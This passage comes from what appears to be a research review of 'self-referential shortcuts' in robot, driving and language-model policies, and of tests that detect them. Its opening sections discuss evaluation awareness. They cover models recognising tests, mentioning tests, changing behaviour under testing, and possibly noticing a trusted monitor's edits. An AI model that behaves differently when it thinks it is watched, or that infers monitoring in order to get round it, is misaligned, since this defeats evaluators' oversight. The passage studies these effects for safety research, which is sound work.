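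Measurements of internal activity raise the same problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But if the test prompts are school maths problems and the real ones are casual chats, the classifier may be detecting maths. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) argues that smaller models rely more on format and larger ones on context, so similar scores can reflect different abilities.

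These tests also prompt the model to consider the question. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, separately counts how often models mention being in a test without being prompted. Li and colleagues report that such mentions rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out. The model in that report mentioned tests about as often in most of the safety tests as in real use.

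Models may also recognise a test without changing their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models complied noticeably more often in one setting than in the other, and another in which mentioning a test had little effect on behaviour. But Li and colleagues note that several groups have changed safety-related behaviour by strengthening or removing the internal activity associated with tests. An internal representation of testing can therefore affect what a model does, even if the model doesn't mention it.

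### Ingredient or opposite?

One view is that situational awareness builds on cues about a policy's own state. Asvin G. and Lindsey call a model's response to its own text "one ingredient of situational awareness", because a model that understands its circumstances has to represent that its outputs become its inputs. St. Amand and colleagues give a practical example from safety schemes in which a weaker, trusted model edits a stronger model's work. If the stronger model could recognise its own text, it might notice the edits and infer that someone was monitoring it.

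The opposing view is that shortcuts and situational awareness are different in kind, because a shortcut is a failure to track the task and situational awareness is correct knowledge. A car's planner can have an accurate speed reading and still ignore the road, and a model can detect that it is in a test and still answer the question correctly.

Causal delusion best supports this second view. In the two-box game, a model that represented its random choice as its own could infer that the choice reveals nothing about the prize, so recognition would remove the fault. The lenient judges show the opposite effect, because a match between the text and the judge makes the ratings less accurate. Recognition can therefore remove a shortcut or create one, depending on how the policy uses it.

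The evidence fits a modest version of the first view. A policy can't recognise its own output unless some trace of that output is available to it, so using the trace comes before recognising it. But a policy can rely on the trace without recognising it, and the experiments with Llama suggest that the two can depend on different mechanisms. Finding a self-referential shortcut is therefore not evidence that a policy has situational awareness.

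### When "this is a test" becomes a shortcut

The signs of a test can mislead a model. Suppose its training includes 1,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous and should be refused. Testers wrote most of the dangerous ones, so 95 of them have stilted wording, compared with 45 of the 900 harmless ones. The rule "refuse if the wording is stilted" is right for 95 dangerous and 855 harmless requests, or 95% of the total. It would be just as accurate on new requests from the same testers. But if only 5% of dangerous requests in real use are stilted, a model following this rule would fail to refuse the other 95%.

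This rule works like the brake light and requires no knowledge of tests. It is a shortcut but not a self-referential one, because stilted wording is not part of the model's own state. A reasoning model might, however, write "this is probably a test" before it answers. That sentence is part of the model's own text and describes its own situation. If the model then refuses because of the sentence and not because of the danger, it has a self-referential shortcut, even if it is right about being tested.

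In most tests, the wording and the facts support the same answer, so we can't tell from good performance which of them the model used. Singh and colleagues solved a similar problem by adding a condition in which the two explanations predict different results. Researchers could do the same here by varying the wording and the evidence about the circumstances separately, while keeping the dangerous request the same. The evidence should require some inference. For example, one file might name the server that will run the model's commands, and another might show that a testing company owns it.

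| Wording | Evidence in the files | If the model relies on wording | If it infers its circumstances and acts on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stilted | Test | Refuses | Refuses |
| Stilted | Real use | Refuses | Complies |
| Natural | Test | Complies | Refuses |
| Natural | Real use | Complies | Complies |

A model that tracks the task would refuse in all four cases. To test whether the model's own conclusion matters, researchers could also delete "this is probably a test" from its reasoning, or replace it with "this is probably real", and let the model continue. To test for recognition, they could insert one of these sentences into the reasoning themselves and ask the model whether it had written it. If the model denied writing the sentence but still acted on it, its behaviour would depend on text in its own turn that it did not recognise as its own.

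The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* takes a step in this direction by using records of real work that the researchers' colleagues did with Claude Code, a programming agent, to separate the effect of an unusual task from that of an artificial environment. The researchers also warn that some suspicion may be unavoidable, because many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes work that people probably don't yet give to these models.

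## What the cases share, where they differ, and which tests detect the shortcut

In each case so far, a policy's own state went together with the right action in training, and something later broke that link.

| Case | Own-state input | Why it predicted the right action | What broke the link | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game players and simple controllers | Previous action | The expert's successive actions were alike | The policy's own errors replaced the expert's actions | Finding the true causes by running the policy; expert labels for the policy's own runs |
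| Policies with past observations | Last action, worked out from the observations | The expert usually went on doing the same thing | The right action changed, or the policy made mistakes missing from the recordings | Removing excess information about the last action; keeping only key moments |
| Self-driving cars | Speed and recent path | A stopped car usually stays stopped, and a moving car keeps moving | The speed came from the planner's own choices | Hiding the recent path in some training examples; predicting speed from images; reinforcement learning |
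| Robot arm with a pen | Gripper height | The table always had the same height | Researchers moved the table | Removing the readings and using relative movements |
| Humanoid robot | Starting arm pose | Each pose went with one side | The apple lay on the other side | Pairing every pose with both sides, though one bias survived |
| Correction network | Action proposed by the main model | The proposal was part of the training label | The network cancelled the proposal and substituted a worse action | Withholding the proposal |
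| Language model adding numbers | Its earlier answers | Possibly because writers who make mistakes tend to make more | The right answer did not depend on earlier mistakes | Written reasoning in some models; a shorter history |
| Chat model | Its earlier replies | Earlier text is usually a sound basis for what follows | The model had replied before it had the whole task | Deleting the replies in some tasks; training the model to rely on them less |

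In the games, the driving tests and the conversations, the policy's own choices produced the misleading input. The robot arm and the humanoid failed without this feedback, because researchers had moved the table or set the arm's pose before the run began. Changing an input in a single recorded frame can reveal the shortcut in either group, but only a rollout shows how much harm the feedback does.

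The cases also differ in whether the policy can do without the input. A robot arm with good cameras and relative movements can often work without its gripper's position. A driving policy needs the car's speed, and a language model needs its earlier text, so engineers usually have to change the training instead of removing the input.

A remedy that works in one case may fail in another. Waymo's engineers hid the planner's past path in half of the training examples and made other changes, after which the planner drove a real car. When Wen and colleagues randomly hid past observations in six simulated tasks, the policies did worse on five of the tasks than policies given the unaltered history.

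### Which causes more data, larger models or reasoning remove

If a policy's own state predicts the task state in the recordings, adding more recordings of the same kind does not remove the correlation. The humanoid's starting pose would have predicted the apple's side just as reliably in 3,000 demonstrations as in 300. Data that breaks the correlation does help, as when researchers recorded every pose with apples on both sides. A larger network can still learn the correlation, and writing out its reasoning does not necessarily prevent a model from relying on it. One driving model that did so still planned its speed mostly from the car's past motion.

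Slow learning from images is a different problem, because the recordings may already contain what the policy needs. Lu and colleagues slowed down learning from proprioception so that the image part of the network could catch up. The loss fell more slowly at first but ended lower than with ordinary training. This suggests that ordinary training had settled on an easily learned rule even though the same data supported a better one.

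Changing how the network combined its inputs was not enough. Across eight simulated tasks, policies that used images alone averaged about 73%, while policies that added proprioception in three common ways averaged 64% to 65%. With the slower learning, all three did better than images alone. A better pretrained image encoder may also help, since one diffusion policy with such an encoder did almost as well without proprioception as with it.

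The copycat policies show the opposite pattern. When Wen and colleagues removed excess information about the previous action, held-out error in Hopper rose about tenfold, but reward more than doubled. The shortcut fit the expert's recordings better, so longer or better-balanced training on those recordings would not necessarily remove it. Whether a repair raises or lowers held-out error is therefore a clue to the shortcut's cause.

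More data helps most directly when the training set covers too few histories, but the amount needed can be large. In the mug-swapping task of Sobol Mark and colleagues, a policy with plain history eventually caught up as they added demonstrations. In their password task, shortening the action chunks made such a policy much worse but hardly affected one that received the true number of buttons pressed, so the difficulty was in working out progress from the history rather than in pressing the buttons. A larger network can't learn from situations missing from the data, but recordings of the policy's own attempts can supply them.

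In the correction network, the label contains the input, so according to Guo and colleagues, no amount of data removes the shortcut, but more data and a larger network can make it harmless. A larger network might also learn to infer a withheld proposal from the images.

Training a model to predict the next word on more text of the same kind doesn't teach it to discount its own guesses, but training it on its own choices and their results can. Making models larger or having them reason only partly protects against this shortcut. Even the largest models made more errors after a history of wrong answers when they answered without reasoning first, and wrong drafts misled many reasoning models.

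A more capable model also doesn't necessarily cope better with a conversation. Among the five models that Li, Fu and colleagues tested, Grok 4.5 scored highest when it received the whole instruction at once, but GPT-5.6 Luna's score dropped the least when the instruction arrived in pieces.

### What each test can and cannot show

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between held-out error and rollout success | The policy has a fault that the recordings don't reveal | Which input is responsible, if any |
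| Baseline blind to the task | A policy can pass the benchmark without information about the task | Whether any other policy ignores that information |
| Removing an input and retraining | Whether a policy needs the input | What the original policy relied on |
| Masking an input in a finished policy | The policy's output depends on the input | Whether the policy failed only because the masked input was unfamiliar |
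| Shifted or swapped own state | The action changes when the right action stays the same | How training produced the dependence |
| Action predictability ratio | The policy repeats itself more than the expert does | Whether repetition caused the failures |
| Edited history and unedited replay | Earlier text changed the result by more than chance | Whether it matters who wrote the text |
| Probe of internal activations | Information is present in the network | Whether the network uses it |

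A gap between held-out error and rollout success is a reason to investigate, but ordinary covariate shift or different lighting can also cause it. A comparison policy that receives the true task state, like the one in the password task, can narrow the possible causes. If it succeeds where the ordinary policy fails, the ordinary policy probably isn't working out the task state correctly.

A blind baseline tests the benchmark. A driving planner without cameras did this for nuScenes when it matched camera-based planners there. The predictability ratio needs only recorded actions, so engineers can easily add it to tests they already run. It was above 1 in all six of Wen and colleagues' tasks, but a fallen robot or a policy with random outputs can distort it.

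### Masking and unfamiliar inputs

Masking usually means replacing an input with zeros or a blank image. The network may never have received such an input in training, so its response can be arbitrary. For example, if a gripper's height was always between 80 and 110 cm in the demonstrations, a reading of zero would mean that the gripper is on the floor. If the robot fails after this change, the policy may still have been using the height sensibly before it was masked.

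Retraining without the input avoids this, but it tests whether the task requires the input, not whether the original policy depended on it. One robot policy failed far more often when its proprioception was set to zero, yet did slightly better when trained without it.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues therefore used a different test for each question. They compared separately trained policies to judge whether proprioception was worth including. They traced its effect inside a finished policy by switching it off on 180 recorded examples and leaving everything else the same.

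For each example, one study measured the cosine of the angle between the change that the readings made to the predicted action and the change needed to reach the expert's action. The cosine is 1 if the two changes point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. In one version of the network, it was 0.08 with a single reading and 0.27 with a short history. The short history also led to more successful rollouts. The positive cosines show that the readings moved the predicted action towards the expert's in recordings. A shortcut would do the same there, so the measure can't distinguish sound use of the readings from a shortcut.

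### Shifting or swapping the own state

Shifting or swapping a robot's reported state can avoid giving the policy unfamiliar values. When Zhao and colleagues corrected the reported gripper height for the new table, the reading returned to its usual range and success rose from 0 to 30 out of 30. The joint swap on the humanoid removed the preference for the wrong hand in one pose and created it in another. In both tests, the correct action stayed the same while the reported state changed.

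When such a test finds no effect, researchers need to know whether the change was large enough to matter. In *LIBERO-RIG*, noise in the reported hand position barely changed success, which averaged 93.1% across eight models at the middle noise level and 93.2% without noise. To check whether the noise was too small, the researchers put the same noise into the arm's controller for one model, OpenVLA-OFT. At 2 cm, success was 47% with noise in the controller and 96% with noise only in the policy's input. The noise was therefore large enough to disrupt the task when it affected the arm's movements, but this policy hardly responded to the same amount of noise in the reported hand position.

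The benchmark also included models that never receive the input being changed. NORA has no access to the wrist camera, yet 30 of its 2,000 runs ended differently when the researchers moved that camera. The policy can't have caused those differences, and the researchers did not find the cause. They used these differences to measure background variation and drew no conclusions from effects of that size.

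Researchers can also combine the two kinds of change, moving the robot's body to test whether a policy responds to its pose and falsifying one sensor reading at a time to test which sensor provides the cue.

### Editing what a language model wrote

The equivalent test for language models is to edit their history. Researchers can also replay the history unedited, to separate the effect of the edit from ordinary variation between runs. In the conversations that Li, Fu and colleagues tested, a gain of 0.085 remained after this comparison. Using replacement text of the same length separates the effect of the history's content from that of the amount of input. Zhao, Chen and colleagues controlled for this in a robot by filling its history with copies of its current reading. To find out whether it matters that the model wrote the text, researchers also have to present the same text as someone else's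 work.

### Probes of internal activity

A probe is usually a small network trained to recover some fact from another network's internal activity. If it succeeds, the fact is present in that activity, but the policy may not use it. For example, a driving network may represent the brake light because the light is part of the dashboard, yet brake based only on the road.

A probe that fails can be more informative, because a policy can't use information that its features lack. Wen and colleagues trained a probe to recover the previous action in Hopper from a policy's internal features and the next action. Its error was 0.0004 for the ordinary policy and 0.0060 after they removed excess information about the previous action. A probe that received only the next action had an error of 0.0050, so the repaired features didn't help the first probe. A more powerful probe might still have found information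 that this one missed.

What a probe finds also depends on the layer it reads. *STAR* (2026) masked the parts of the image that mattered for a robot's movement and measured how much this changed the internal representation of the action. The results suggest that visual evidence builds up from the early to the middle layers of robot models and fades in the late ones. A probe of a middle layer might therefore find the object's position even if little of that information reaches the final movement.

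The data a probe is tested on matters as much as the layer it reads. When Sobol Mark and colleagues trained a network to count the buttons pressed, its count became more accurate on expert recordings but much less accurate on the policy's own runs. Testing the probe only on recordings would have made the change look like an improvement.

Li, Fu and colleagues looked for an internal sign that an earlier reply was affecting Qwen3-14B's final answer. They compared edits that improved the answer with edits that made no difference, and measured how far each edit moved the model's internal activity at later points in the conversation. Across all tasks, the helpful edits moved the activity less, but within the same conversation they moved it more. The overall comparison was misleading because the two groups of edits contained different mixes of tasks.

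The amount of attention the model gave to a reply did not show whether editing that reply would help. The researchers also moved the internal activity back to its original value to see whether the edit's benefit disappeared. This tests whether the model uses that activity, not just whether it is present, but the effect was too uncertain to establish a link. No single internal measure worked across the tasks.

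### The crossed test

A crossed test pairs each of two own states with each of two task states. For the humanoid, the own state is its starting pose and the task state is the side the apple is on. The table shows how often the robot used its right hand in 20 runs of each combination. These results are invented.

| Starting pose | Apple on the left | Apple on the right | Effect of the apple's side |
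|---|---|---|---|
| Pose A | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | (19 − 18) / 20 = 0.05 |
| Pose B | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | (18 − 2) / 20 = 0.80 |

The robot uses the shortcut only in pose A, where it nearly always reaches with its right hand, wherever the apple is. In pose B, it nearly always uses the hand nearer the apple.

Testing only some of the conditions in the table could hide this. With the apple always on the right, the robot uses the correct hand in 19 runs from pose A and 18 from pose B, so both poses look fine. If every run starts from pose B, it uses the correct hand in 36 of 40 runs. Averaging the apple's effect over the two poses gives 0.425, which suggests a moderate response to the apple that the policy shows in neither pose.

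Twenty runs per cell are enough to show that the apple's side has a greater effect in pose B than in pose A. The difference is 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.50 to 1.00. In pose A, the interval for the effect is about −0.11 to 0.21, so the runs don't rule out some influence from the apple.

The researchers also have to check that the correct action is possible in every cell. If the left arm can't reach the apple from pose A, using the right hand is sensible. For each altered set-up, *LIBERO-RIG* confirmed that either a controller with full information about the change or at least one of the tested models could do the task.

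Jung and Park ran a larger version of this test, with 17 starting poses and the apple on the left, in the centre or on the right. Success depended on the combination of pose and policy. From one pose, it ranged from 15% to 95% across policies.

The same design works for language models. In the running-sum task, the model's own state could be a history of correct or wrong answers, and the task state could be one of two next words. If the words are worth 20 and 50, the new total should be 30 higher for the second word, whatever the history contains.

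In some tasks, the right action also depends on the agent's own state. A car should brake for a pedestrian at both 30 and 50 km/h, but it has to start earlier at 50, so a policy that responded identically at both speeds would be wrong. For these tasks, researchers need to work out the right action for each combination of the agent's state and the external situation, and compare the policy's actions with those.

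A crossed test shows what a policy depends on, but not how it learned that dependence. Researchers can trace the fault to the training data by checking whether pose A was paired with the right hand in the demonstrations, then training a new policy on data without that link.

### An order of testing

It makes sense to start with tests that need no rollouts and leave the expensive ones until there is something specific to test.

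1. Check whether the software passes the own-state input to the network. Even if it doesn't, the images may reveal the same information.
2. Count how often each own state occurs with each task state in the recordings, and train a baseline that receives only the own state. If the baseline scores well, the benchmark can't rule out a shortcut.
3. Change the own state in recorded examples and measure the change in the next action. Then do the same for the task state. This is how Lee found that the drone policy relied on its last command and almost ignored the image and the goal. For policies with random outputs, the change has to be larger than the variation between repeated runs on the same input.
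4. Run the policy and compare its success with its held-out error. The predictability ratio, and a check for runs in which the robot never starts, can suggest which own states to examine.
5. Run the crossed test with the own states that look most suspicious. For a language model, include unedited replays.
6. Retrain the policy after breaking the suspected link in the data, and repeat the crossed test. If the fault disappears, this is good evidence of its cause and also provides a repair.

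Probes are most useful after the third step, when researchers know that an input affects the action and want to find where in the network this happens.

To pass, a policy must respond correctly to the task in every tested state of its own. Changing that state should have no meaningful effect on what the policy does when the right action stays the same, but the policy must respond when the change calls for a different action.

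The researchers should decide in advance how large an effect they need to rule out. If they want to rule out a difference of more than 10 percentage points between two poses, and the policy uses the correct hand about 90% of the time in both, they need about 70 runs per cell, not 20. They should also run the test on a policy deliberately trained to use the shortcut, to confirm that the test detects it.

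When a policy passes a test, the result applies only to that trained policy and the range of conditions tested. In the pen task, a version of π0 failed in all 60 trials with the table 8 cm lower or 10 cm higher than in training. On two sets of tasks in *LIBERO-RIG*, another version of π0 succeeded in about 95% of runs at the normal table height and still averaged 86% when the table was 1 to 10 cm higher or lower.
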